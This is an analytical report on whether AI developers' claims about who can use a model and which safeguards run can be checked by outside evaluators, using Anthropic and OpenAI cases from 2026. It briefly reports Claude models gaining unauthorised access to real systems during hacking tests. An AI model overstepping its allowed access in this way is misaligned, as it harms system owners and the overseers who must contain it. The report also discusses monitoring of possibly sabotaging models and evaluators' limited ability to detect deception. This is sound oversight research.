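The month also begins only when the developer notices the problem. Clymer and colleagues rely on red teamers who keep attacking the product throughout its deployment. Such a team would probably notice a new jailbreak circulating online, but because it would be working through ordinary accounts, it would have had no reason to notice the gap in Anthropic's filters on contractor traffic.

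## What happened when access was later widened?

The best-documented change of access concerns Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with unusually strong hacking abilities. In April 2026, Anthropic excluded harm through outside use from its assessment of the model's alignment risk because the model was not available to the public. Nine weeks later, it released a slightly stronger model that anyone could use.

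Developers sometimes widen access on purpose and add safeguards when they do. People can also gain access to a model without permission, and a model can be in wider use than evaluators or the public have heard. All three happened with Anthropic's models in the first half of 2026.

| Date in 2026 | Who had access | Anthropic's published view of the alignment risk from outside use |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Anthropic's staff | None yet |
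| Some weeks before 7 April | Many of the launch partners as well | None yet |
| 7 April | Eleven named partners and over 40 more organisations; also, reportedly, a few unauthorised users | Left out, because there was no general access |
| 2 June | About 150 more organisations, once they met security requirements | No new assessment in the announcement |
| 9 June | Anyone, through Fable 5; existing Mythos Preview users, through Mythos 5 | Two outside pathways assessed |
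| 12 June | No customers for Fable 5 or Mythos 5; some early testers kept Mythos Preview | As on 9 June |
| 26 June | More than 100 American institutions, for Mythos 5 | As on 9 June |
| 1 July | Anyone again, through Fable 5 | As on 9 June |

### What relied on the April restriction

Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview widely on 24 February. Before that, the company held its first 24-hour alignment review, to gain some assurance that the model would not damage internal systems.

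On 7 April, Anthropic announced a programme for finding and fixing flaws in important software. *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven partners, including Google, Microsoft, Apple and the Linux Foundation, and mentions more than 40 other organisations with access to Mythos Preview. It also states that Anthropic did not plan to make the model generally available, though it hoped eventually to offer models of the same class at scale.

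In the system card, Anthropic explained that the model's hacking skills could speed up attacks if many people had access to it. A footnote added that the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risk, had not required it to hold the model back. Anthropic had restricted access by choice, and the policy did not oblige it to continue doing so.

Anthropic also published a risk update that day, on harm from the model's own misaligned actions. Its 2025 pilot report had included two pathways outside the company, through other AI developers and through major governments. The new update listed six pathways, all within Anthropic. It said that the lack of general access reduced the risks from outside use "to the extent that we do not consider them in this report". Any outside reviewer of the update would have been assessing an analysis that left those risks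 out.

Other conclusions from April did not depend on restricting access. Anthropic judged that the risk from novel chemical and biological weapons would stay low, with substantial uncertainty, even if it released the model to everyone. For known weapons, it relied on filters, which it applied to Mythos Preview even though the model had few users. The restriction mattered most for hacking, where the partners needed the same abilities a criminal would want, and for the misalignment pathways that Anthropic had set aside.

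Excluding some partners was easier to defend than excluding others. Anthropic later wrote that most of the risk in the pathway through other AI developers comes from companies that build frontier models. Google is such a company, and it had access to Mythos Preview in April. The best defence of the exclusion is that partners were using the model for security work, which gave it few chances to steer anyone's research.

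Partners also began using the model for more kinds of work. In April Anthropic expected them to look for vulnerabilities, secure devices and run simulated attacks on their own systems. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that by June many partners were also using the model to write patches and check software before release. A misaligned model that writes patches can add flaws as well as hide the ones it finds. Anthropic treats hidden weaknesses in its own code as a risk pathway. Its risk update addressed neither the new kinds of work nor the wider set of users.

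The risk was probably still small. Anthropic had found no sign that the model had stable dangerous goals, and partners worked with third parties to sort through its findings. A short argument along those lines would have been easy to publish in April.

### From 50 partners to the public

Anthropic made its first planned expansion of the programme on 2 June, from roughly 50 partners to about 200. The new partners were based in more than 15 countries, and many ran power, water, healthcare or communications systems. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access, so probably fewer than 200 partners were using the model that day.

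Anthropic said it had worked closely with its partners, the security industry and the US government before expanding access. The announcement contained no new risk assessment, and the change log of the April risk update lists only one revision, from 10 April. If anyone reconsidered the excluded pathways at this point, neither document records it.

Anthropic also wrote on 2 June that general access would need highly robust safeguards, which it and, as far as it knew, every other developer had "yet to develop". It released Fable 5 a week later. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes thousands of hours of attacks on Fable 5's safeguards by outside testers in the weeks before launch. Anthropic may have meant that the safeguards were not yet precise enough, or the announcement may have lagged behind the engineering. An evaluator who took the 2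 June sentence at face value would have assumed that general access was some way off.

This time Anthropic did reassess. In the system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that general access brought two more pathways into scope: undermining research at other well-resourced AI developers, and undermining decisions within major governments. It gave the following reasons for thinking the risk small:

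| Reason | Other AI developers | Major governments |
|---|---|---|
| The model is unlikely to attempt sabotage | Moderate | Moderate |
| Limits on use | Moderate: the terms of service forbid such use, and a safeguard makes the model less useful for it | Moderate: governments adopt new technology cautiously and give it limited permissions |
| Monitoring | Weak | Weak |

Anthropic made these ratings itself. It rated monitoring as weak because it can see much less of what its models do at other organisations than at its own. It expected users to notice harmful steps anyway, because the model's actions would look clumsy or inexplicable.

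Anthropic concluded that the overall risk from misalignment was very low, but higher than for models before Mythos Preview, which was essentially its conclusion in April. The executive summary of the same system card calls the risk "low", so a reader comparing the documents could easily see a change that Anthropic did not intend. Anthropic had already assessed both pathways for Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, which were publicly available, so it mainly had to ask whether the new model increased the risk from them.

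These documents cover the outside pathways once a model is generally available. But the risk depends on which organisations use the model, for what, and with which permissions. It could be higher with 50 partners that include a rival AI developer than with thousands of small businesses. Twelve companies using a model to write their own core software may pose more risk than a million people using it to draft emails.

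The April statement was also about one named model, and it remained true. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview restricted but publicly released a successor that scored 161 on the company's overall capability index, compared with 159 for Mythos Preview, and that built a working Firefox exploit in 88.4% of trials, compared with 70.8%. An evaluator checking in July could have confirmed that Mythos Preview was still restricted, while the public was using a model at least as capable, with only the safeguards limiting what people could do with it.

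The wider release barely affected some risk conclusions. METR tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and judged the model probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. METR could not establish an upper limit on the model's ability from those tasks and relied partly on a small amount of evidence from Anthropic. But its judgement was about the model's research ability, which does not depend on how many customers have access.

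The April conclusion about novel biological weapons did not depend on restricted access either, but Anthropic rated the risk higher for Mythos 5. In one exercise, six pairs, each with a biologist and an AI specialist, used Mythos 5 to design a defence against an engineered crop disease. Two of the three pairs with generalist biologists outperformed all three pairs with specialist biologists. Anthropic had also reworded the threshold since April, so the two conclusions are not strictly comparable.

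Vetted access has kept growing. On 6 October Anthropic announced three tiers of access for security professionals, who can apply for stronger models with fewer blocks. In June it had written that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced hacking tools. Suppose one in 10,000 people who pass vetting is dangerous. A developer could accurately describe programmes of 200 and 200,000 members as "vetted users only", but the expected number of dangerous members would be 0.02 in the first and 20 in the second.

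### Unauthorised users

On 7 April Anthropic was telling the public that only selected organisations had Mythos Preview. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that a handful of people in a private Discord group got into the model that same day. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group reportedly guessed the model's location from details of Anthropic's past practices, which hackers had earlier taken from Mercor, an AI training startup. They were still using the model when Bloomberg published its report about two weeks later, though reportedly not for cyberattacks.

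Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's environment. According to The Next Web, the company had no evidence that the access had affected its core systems or spread beyond that environment. Anthropic's June announcement about the larger programme does not mention the incident.

The breach did little to weaken the conclusion about misalignment, since the people who got in were a few hobbyists, not a rival AI developer or a government. It weakened the case for restricting access much more. Anthropic had limited the model to selected organisations because it was so good at hacking, but some of the first people to use it outside those organisations had not been vetted, and a criminal could have used the same route.

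David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Fortune that a leak was bound to happen, because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. Wider access does make a leak more likely. If each organisation independently had a 1% chance of letting the model out in a given year, the chance of at least one leak would be about 40% with 50 organisations and about 87% with 200. Lindner also said that if a Discord group had got in, China already had too. That claim goes well beyond the evidence, because the group had help from someone inside a contractor.

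An evaluator who applied this calculation to the partner list would still have missed the actual route, which ran through a company working for Anthropic. Partners could also reach Mythos Preview through Amazon, Google and Microsoft cloud services. A realistic count of the places where access could fail would include vendors and cloud platforms as well as the listed partners.

Vendors have also failed to limit what models can reach. In July Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents during hacking tests. Anthropic said the models could reach the internet because an outside company's test environment was misconfigured. The accuracy of developers' statements about access and containment thus depends partly on how well other firms have set up their systems.

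The Discord group apparently used the model where it was running and did not copy it, so Anthropic could in principle cut them off, which it could not do if someone stole the weights. In June Anthropic wrote that a determined, well-resourced state could have a significant chance of accessing Mythos 5's biological abilities without safeguards, for instance by stealing the weights. It took some comfort from its assessment that such states were not currently prioritising this. Anthropic's conclusion therefore relied partly on the intentions of foreign governments, which it can only estimate and most outside evaluators cannot check.

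### Access that was already wider than people knew

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview after six weeks of wide internal use and several weeks of use by many partners. It published no system card or risk update until 7 April, and a dispute followed over whether its policy had required earlier publication. Fortune had already revealed the model's existence after Anthropic left details of it in a publicly accessible database.

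Some people outside Anthropic knew more than others. METR tested an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview and had non-public information from Anthropic for its Frontier Risk Report. But anyone who judged Anthropic's abilities in March from its public models alone would have been judging Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic described the step from that model to Mythos Preview as larger than the step between previous releases.

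The gap lasted longer for people who wanted to try the abilities themselves. Anthropic's staff had a model of this class 105 days before the public did. In its 2025 forecast of OpenAI's progress, METR allowed for 60 days of earlier internal use. The comparison is loose, because METR was estimating how far a different company was ahead of METR's own tests, but a 60-day allowance would have been 45 days too short here. If abilities double every four months, an extra 45 days raises an estimate of the company's in-house abilities by about 30%.

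Bloomberg's report on the Discord group's access also revealed that Anthropic's 7 April list of users had been incomplete from the start, though Anthropic may well not have known. The missing filters on contractor traffic are a similar case. In both cases, the premise could be false without anyone changing a plan, so an evaluator watching for new releases would have had no reason to look again.

### When a government decides who has access

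Three days after launching Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic received a US export control order barring all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from both models. Anthropic switched the models off for every customer. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some early testers, including Cisco and the security firm Dragos, kept the older Mythos Preview, while the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, lost access.

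The government restored access in stages. *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026) reports that on 26 June it allowed Anthropic to release Mythos 5 to more than 100 American institutions, including major companies and government agencies. In a letter quoted by Fortune (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that work on the risks had "yielded significant progress". Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reports that the government lifted the remaining controls on the evening of 30 June and that customers were to get Fable 5 back the next day. According to MeriTalk, Anthropic had strengthened its safeguards and agreed to cooperate more closely with the government.

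Someone outside Anthropic forced a reassessment, but it concerned the hacking safeguards. Restoring access also affected the risk pathway through governments, because government agencies were among the first institutions to get Mythos 5 back. Anthropic's June assessment of that pathway relied on governments using its models in limited and restricted ways.

The evidence for Anthropic's picture of slow government adoption is mixed. *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026) reports complaints from agency technology leaders on 10 June that they had no clear direction on how to get the model or use it on their networks. Those complaints fit Anthropic's picture. Two weeks later, an American official said that Mythos had found vulnerabilities in classified government systems during a red-team exercise, according to *Anthropic’s Mythos found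 flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (Constantin, 2026). A supervised test is restricted use, but these systems are among the most sensitive. Anthropic acknowledged that its limited view of government use made realistic testing before release harder.

Since July, developers may not have had the final say on their lists of users. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) cites a CNBC report that the partner lists for Project Glasswing and for Daybreak, a similar OpenAI programme, now need government approval. The White House describes participation as voluntary, but CNBC's two sources dispute this. If the sources are right, a developer can tell an evaluator whom it wants to admit but cannot promise that the list will stay the same. The government could shorten the list, as it did on 12 June, or add agencies that the developer would not have chosen.

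The US government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to Sobhan (2026) in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. METR published its report on GPT-5.6 Sol the day OpenAI began a limited release. METR based its conclusions mostly on the model's limited ability, so a wider release would probably have changed them little. But a conclusion about misuse by hackers would have depended heavily on who the partners were and how long the limit lasted.

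### How far these cases generalise

Nearly all of this evidence comes from one company over about eight months, but it shows that a premise about access can go out of date quickly. Anthropic set aside the outside pathways on 7 April and had to consider them on 9 June for the next model of the same class. A review of the April conclusion planned for six months later would have come too late.

The known cases are not enough to estimate how often this happens, because they include only changes that a company announced or a journalist uncovered. Anthropic also publishes unusually detailed documents, which let outsiders compare its statement in April with its actions in June. Outsiders cannot make that comparison for a developer that never writes down its assumptions about access. Counting cases by company would therefore partly measure how much each company discloses.

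There is even less evidence on reassessment. Anthropic assessed the two outside pathways for Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, which suggests that it does this routinely for general releases. It published no similar assessment with the June expansion, and its change log for the April update has no entry about the breach. No comparable series of documents from OpenAI or Google has come to light, so it is unknown whether other developers do better or worse.

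None of these cases shows that a low-risk conclusion was wrong. The Discord group reportedly attacked nobody, and Anthropic reached the same level of risk when it considered the outside pathways in June. Anthropic had just decided to release the model, however, so its June conclusion is weaker evidence than an independent assessment would have been. METR later agreed that the misalignment risk was low, but this was not a fully independent assessment either, because it relied on Anthropic's own account of how people were using the models.

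## How can a statement about deployment be checked?

An evaluator can check a developer's account of how it deploys a model by asking for the account in writing, questioning staff, reading the company's records, using the released product as a customer would, or placing its own people inside the company. Each method suits some statements better than others.

| Method | What it can show about access | What it can show about internal use | What it can show about safeguards |
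|---|---|---|---|
| Written answers | Who the company says has the model | What the company says its staff use it for | Which filters and monitors the company says are running |
| Interviews with staff | Whether staff know of other users or coming launches | How a team works with the model in practice | Whether the people who run a safeguard agree with the official description |
| Settings, logs and monitoring records | Which accounts used the model | What agents may do and have done | How much activity the safeguards covered |
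| Observation from outside | Whether the public can get the model | Nothing | Whether the filters work on the evaluator's own account |
| Working inside the company | As for records and interviews, if customers are within the evaluator's remit | The fullest picture | How monitors and controls hold up under live tests |

### Written answers

A written answer records what a company claimed and when, so people who know the claim is wrong can dispute it. In its 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report, METR asked Anthropic to let Anthropic employees read the answers on the assurance checklist. It also asked whether any employee had blown the whistle over the report or the documents behind it. Anthropic replied that its whistleblowing policies covered the report and that nobody had reported a sabotage-related breach of its safety policy.

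Such measures, like legal penalties for false statements, mainly discourage lying. They do less about honest mistakes, which follow-up questions can help catch. Anthropic first told METR that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again and found that the pressure may not have been negligible.

An answer's value also depends on whether its wording is specific enough to check. OpenAI's assurance in 2025 that "some human oversight" covered security-critical work would be hard to prove false. If OpenAI had instead said, "In October, a person approved every command that our agents ran on servers holding passwords," a single unapproved command would be enough to disprove it.

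Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of auditing is premature because companies do not yet make structured, standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify. That seems right about claims that a model will not try to escape human control, since nobody has a settled way to measure this. It is less true of deployment, where questions such as whether a filter ran on a request have definite answers. Developers could make precise statements about filters, permissions and customer numbers now, without waiting for progress in alignment science.

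### Interviews with staff

METR's 2025 trial of interviews is the best-documented attempt to check a developer's written answers against what its staff believe. Anthropic posted an open call on Slack for volunteers who knew the relevant subjects, and METR could privately contact them and other employees to arrange one-to-one conversations. METR wanted people who had not seen Anthropic's answers. It had held only one such interview by the time it published, and noticed no substantial inconsistency. The trial showed that a company will agree to the procedure, but provided little evidence about whether the answers were accurate.

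Suppose one in ten of the employees METR could have interviewed knew that a particular answer was wrong and would have said so. Interviewing one randomly chosen employee would reveal the error 10% of the time, interviewing ten about 65%, and interviewing 22 about 90%. Volunteers aren't a random sample, though. Choosing people by job would probably work better than adding more volunteers, because the engineer who maintains a filter knows more about its coverage than twenty colleagues who have only heard that it exists.

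Letting all staff read the answers gives more people a chance to object, but it leaves fewer who can be interviewed without having read them. An evaluator could avoid this conflict by interviewing staff first.

Staff are a particularly good source on internal use. They know which work they give to a model and how carefully they read its output, and logs record little of that. They may also know that a wider launch is under discussion. But they can't report a gap nobody has noticed. Anthropic's biological filters were missing from contractor traffic for about eleven months, and an employee who believed the filters covered everyone would have sincerely said so.

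Evaluators can also compare findings with each other. During the 2025 review, METR got permission to ask Apollo Research what it had seen when it tested an early version of Claude Opus 4. Such exchanges give evaluators evidence that does not come from the developer, although METR needed permission for this one.

### Settings, logs and monitoring records

Permission settings show what an agent is allowed to do at the moment someone reads them. Access logs show which accounts used a model over some period. Monitoring records show which activity the monitors covered, what they flagged, and how staff responded.

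An evaluator can learn a lot by comparing two records that a company keeps for different purposes. Suppose the servers answered a million requests in one day, but the filter recorded checking only 940,000. The other 60,000 went through unfiltered, and the evaluator would next need to find out whose they were. The filter's log alone would not show the gap, because requests that bypass the filter leave no entry in it. The Next Web reported that 133 million contractor chats at Anthropic went unfiltered, a gap that should stand out in such a comparison.

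Access logs are weaker evidence when someone uses a valid login. The Discord group that reached Claude Mythos Preview reportedly got in through a vendor's environment, so the log may have shown only an ordinary vendor account. A capable model may find a way around a restriction, which makes settings weaker evidence too. In their September 2026 proposal on embedded assessments, Charnock and colleagues therefore want evaluators to examine both the restrictions a developer puts on its internal agents and whether the agents can bypass them.

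For monitoring, they propose checking whether monitors cover the activity that matters, whether those monitors reliably flag harmful behaviour, and whether staff review the flags properly. A company could do well on the first two and still miss an attack because nobody reads the alerts at weekends.

In 2025 METR considered testing Anthropic's monitors on its own collection of misbehaviour. It dropped the idea after talking to Anthropic's researchers, because the behaviours in the collection did not match the ones the monitors were meant to detect. METR also advised Anthropic to put more effort into documenting incidents and sharing them with reviewers. A company's report that it found no worrying incidents is reassuring only if the company looked hard for them.

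Even evaluators with access may have too much material to analyze reliably. In July and August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control misbehaving AI systems, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face breach. According to Charnock and colleagues, the evaluators could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. The incident was so large that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

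### Observation from outside

Anyone can test a released product without the developer's help. METR tested the DeepSeek and Qwen models this way, and their developers could not edit or veto the results. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, but companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access and tokens, the units they use to measure use of their models.

An outside observer can check whether a model is on sale, what the company asks of new customers, and whether a filter blocks a harmful request. One person who gets access under an invented company name can disprove the claim that only vetted firms have access. A failed attempt is much weaker evidence that the claim is true, since others may know a better way to get in.

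Evaluators should check a statement about deployment using ordinary accounts, because a developer that recognises an evaluator's account may treat it differently. Sometimes there are good reasons for this, as when OpenAI turned off bans for UK AISI's testers. Evaluators should also test the whole product. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that the software around a model can let a weaker model outperform a stronger one, but that testing a complete agent is still expensive.

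Outside observation is useless for internal deployment, since no customer would notice if the permissions of a model like Anthropic's Model 2 changed.

### Working inside the company

Embedded evaluators are outsiders with employee-like access to a developer's systems and staff. In September 2026, Apollo Research argued for using them because tests of a finished model come too late for some risks and don't examine the company's own procedures.

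Embedding an evaluator at the developer combines the other methods. An embedded evaluator who finds 60,000 unfiltered requests in a log can ask the responsible engineer about them, then check the explanation against the settings. An evaluator who relies on a questionnaire has to know in advance what to ask.

Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026 that it had started giving this kind of access to METR. Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, with access similar to that of the company's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators.

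OpenAI announced its arrangements on 16 November. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the company as offering assessors "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with the responsible staff, depending on what each assessment needs. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own tests capture behaviour such as deception.

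| Arrangement | Access | Subject | Deployment statements it could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, with tools like those of the company's risk assessors | Risk assessments; the November reports covered automated research | How staff use models |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months; selected models, training records, monitoring systems and researchers | Whether models try to subvert oversight, including during internal use | Whether monitoring would detect such attempts |
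| METR at OpenAI | Model versions, transcripts and monitoring records from one training run | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a test of monitors is provisionally agreed | How well the monitors work |
| Transluce at OpenAI | On site for six weeks | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Few |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Researchers who analyse the inside of models | Monitoring and debugging of training | Few |

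Decisions about who outside the company gets a model are mostly outside the evaluators' scope. OpenAI said that its initial assessments focus on alignment and safeguards during training and internal use. Charnock and colleagues also limit their minimum programme to internal use, covering monitoring, agents' permissions and alignment, though they want it to expand. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged more broadly that embedded evaluators would verify adherence to "safety practices and commitments", which could include a commitment about access. But at both companies the evaluators assess and publish, and the developer decides what to deploy.

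Critics think OpenAI's arrangement falls short of the "employee-like access" that its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's Slack. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo Research, Apollo's staff must bring OpenAI in before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them.

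The lack of Slack access is probably the restriction that most hinders checking statements about deployment. Formal documents record the official policy, but a message in a team's channel may be the only record that someone gave an agent extra permissions to finish a job. Mowshowitz was still glad the pilot exists, since nobody had forced OpenAI to run it.

### Vetoes and redactions

An evaluator may find that a statement is false and still be unable to tell the public. In 2025 METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and Anthropic reviewed its text before publication. METR understood informally that Anthropic would check for leaks of confidential information, not judge the conclusions, and Anthropic changed nothing. Anthropic also asked METR to comment publicly on the redactions in Anthropic's own report, including whether the reasons for them were good and whether anything removed was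 material to their disagreements. METR thought the redactions were justified on balance.

Anthropic held an explicit veto when Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed the misalignment section of the August 2026 report, but did not use it. It has no veto under the newer arrangement, as Boero (2026) also reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. Anthropic can still require redactions within predefined categories of sensitive information and, according to EconoTimes, decides what falls within them.

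Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence from METR's November report on the pace of research at Anthropic, but METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk. It could also disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and explained that some redactions were hard to describe clearly without revealing the redacted information.

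Redaction is much better than a veto, because readers get the conclusion and know that something is missing. But if a low-risk finding depends on a redacted fact about internal use, only the company and the evaluator can tell when that fact has changed. Heavy redaction therefore makes it more important for the evaluator to keep its access after it publishes.

OpenAI's terms with Apollo Research, which Mowshowitz quotes, let OpenAI request redactions of confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion. OpenAI may not request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, a right it calls "meta-transparency".

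OpenAI has more control over how Apollo Research can use what its staff say. Apollo Research may publish information from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo Research can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo Research can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Suppose an engineer mentions that the monitors skip one team's agents. If OpenAI confirms this, readers get a company statement. If it refuses and Apollo Research can't find the gap in the records, readers learn only that OpenAI would not attest to something. Repeated refusals on one subject would still suggest where to look next.

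### Dependence on goodwill

Gyges (2026), who writes an AI newsletter, argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and too little independence, and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an auditor of company accounts would normally have to withdraw over such conflicts.

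Apollo Research explains why an evaluator needs to be embedded, but that doesn't answer this objection, because an evaluator with perfect access one day may have none the next. At the end of September, Apollo Research asked for access equivalent to an employee's, and about seven weeks later it accepted a pilot with narrower rules. That was probably a reasonable bargain, but the developer set the limits.

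Charnock and colleagues recommend that developers and evaluators agree in advance on access, independence and legal protections. A developer that denies a request for information should give the evaluator a specific reason. Evaluators should keep editorial control and publish detailed reports at least quarterly. Serious concerns should go to the company's board or a similar body, such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. The developer should also publish its plan for adopting the recommendations.

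These rules let the public see when a company backs out, which is much of what voluntary rules can do. If a quarterly report fails to appear, people will ask why, whereas any company in METR's early 2026 exercise could have pulled out without the public knowing. But the bodies that would hear a complaint still belong to the company, and Charnock and colleagues expect escalation to government only as the practice matures. If an evaluator got in the way of a profitable launch, the developer could end the agreement and accept some bad press.

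The record so far is mildly encouraging. METR said publicly that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed a warning threshold, and Anthropic allowed the statement. But METR also agreed that the risk was low, so the finding was easier for Anthropic to accept than one that would have stopped a launch. No embedded evaluator has yet published a finding that would stop a launch, and publishing one would be a much better test of a developer's goodwill.

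Anthropic compares its arrangement to the use of resident bank examiners, who work inside the banks they oversee. The comparison leaves out the examiners' legal authority, which does not depend on the bank's consent. Anthropic aims to publish a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence.

### Levels of assurance

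An evaluator's conclusion is easier to interpret when readers know how thoroughly the evaluator checked the company's statements. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Miles Brundage and colleagues (2026) propose four AI Assurance Levels for this purpose. The lowest is an audit of a particular system over a limited time. At higher levels, auditors get deeper access and rely less on the company's statements. The highest is continuous verification that should hold up even if the company is trying to deceive the auditors.

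METR's 2025 review would be near the bottom of this scale. METR expected verification to become more important and acknowledged that its practices at the time would not withstand a developer that tried to game the review. The embedded arrangements give evaluators more access for longer, but an evaluator that depends on approved interviewees and requested records would still struggle to detect deliberate deception.

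Giving a whole audit a single level can hide large differences in how the evaluator checked its premises. To support one conclusion, an evaluator might read an agent's permissions directly, learn about the monitors from an engineer, and accept a launch plan on trust. It would help to publish, beside each premise the conclusion depends on, how the evaluator checked it and on what date.

### Plans

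None of these methods can verify that a plan will be carried out, because the people who made it may change their minds. An evaluator can only record the plan, get the developer to agree to binding terms, and follow up.

The record should be specific enough for someone else to check later. For example, "no more than 200 vetted organisations until 1 June, with the current filters" gives a number, a date and a safeguard to check, while "limited release" is too vague. The record should also cover models of similar ability to the one named. Otherwise a developer can keep its word about one model, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview, and still release a stronger one.

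An agreement could then require the developer to notify the evaluator, say, 14 days before changing any of these things. The developer could still change its plans, but doing so without notice would breach the agreement. The notice would also give the evaluator time to redo the affected part of its assessment.

Following up on a developer's statements also helps evaluators judge how far to rely on its later ones. Suppose an evaluator records 20 statements about deployment and finds six months later that three, or 15%, no longer hold. If a new conclusion depends on four statements from the same company, and each has an independent 15% chance of failing within six months, the chance that all four still hold at the end is only about 52%. In practice the failures would tend to happen together, because a single decision to launch can change who has access, which filters run and what staff use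 the model for, all at once.

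## What do company policies and laws require when access or safeguards change?

Few evaluators have a contract that requires a developer to warn them before it changes who can use a model or what safeguards it has. The others depend on rules that already bind the developer. Companies write some of these rules and can change them, while governments impose others. Evaluators need to know which changes the rules cover, who has to act and how quickly, and whether anyone has to notify them.

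### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a voluntary policy on severe harm, which it defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Before a deployment that the framework covers, OpenAI tests the model and writes up the results in a Capabilities Report. If the model crosses a threshold of dangerous ability, OpenAI then writes a Safeguards Report, which describes how severe harm could happen in that deployment, which protections would prevent it, and how much risk remains.

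The framework also covers "any significant change in the deployment conditions of an existing model" that makes either report no longer reasonably applicable. OpenAI's examples are letting customers fine-tune the model, releasing its weights, and adding significant new features. OpenAI therefore treats its finding as dependent on the conditions it assumed, and if those change enough, it has to repeat the process before the changed deployment.

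All of the examples increase what people can do with a model, and none simply lets more people use it. But a Safeguards Report can rest on "trust-based access", the claim that the people who get the model won't use it to cause severe harm. A report based on that claim would clearly stop applying if OpenAI opened the model to everyone. If the report relied on filters instead, OpenAI could reasonably keep using it, even though many more people would be attacking the filters.

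OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders, settles unclear cases and makes recommendations, and OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision. OpenAI's framework does not require the company to tell an evaluator when a change has undermined the evaluator's earlier conclusion. OpenAI promises outside testing only when it decides that a deployment warrants it and good testers are available.

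OpenAI promises that if safeguards weaken without any decision on its part, it will check the evidence and review whether they are still sufficient, but it sets no deadline.

OpenAI may also lower its safeguards on purpose if another developer releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protections. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and acknowledge the change publicly. Evaluators would therefore learn of the change, but perhaps no sooner than the public. Any conclusion that assumes OpenAI's current safeguards depends partly on what its competitors release.

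In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting its framework because its models were approaching or reaching the most serious thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In 2025 it had expected to update the framework before any model got that far. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* named Astra as the company's first model to meet the Critical threshold for hacking, but still linked to the April 2025 version of the framework. That version calls for a halt to further development at that level until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. Axios reported that OpenAI had put its largest planned training run on hold and paused many Astra projects until they could meet a tougher security standard.

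Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* set out early guidelines for documenting the safety of training runs, and the company said it was working on a framework to codify them. Evaluators that rely on OpenAI's policy should therefore record the version.

### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February. It contains these rules on timing:

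- Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. The report covers every publicly deployed model, plus any internal model that Anthropic determines could pose significant risks beyond those of its public models.
- When Anthropic publicly deploys a model that it determines is significantly more capable than any in the latest risk report, it publishes a discussion of how the model changes the analysis.
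- Within 30 days of determining that an internal model belongs in scope, it publishes the same kind of discussion.

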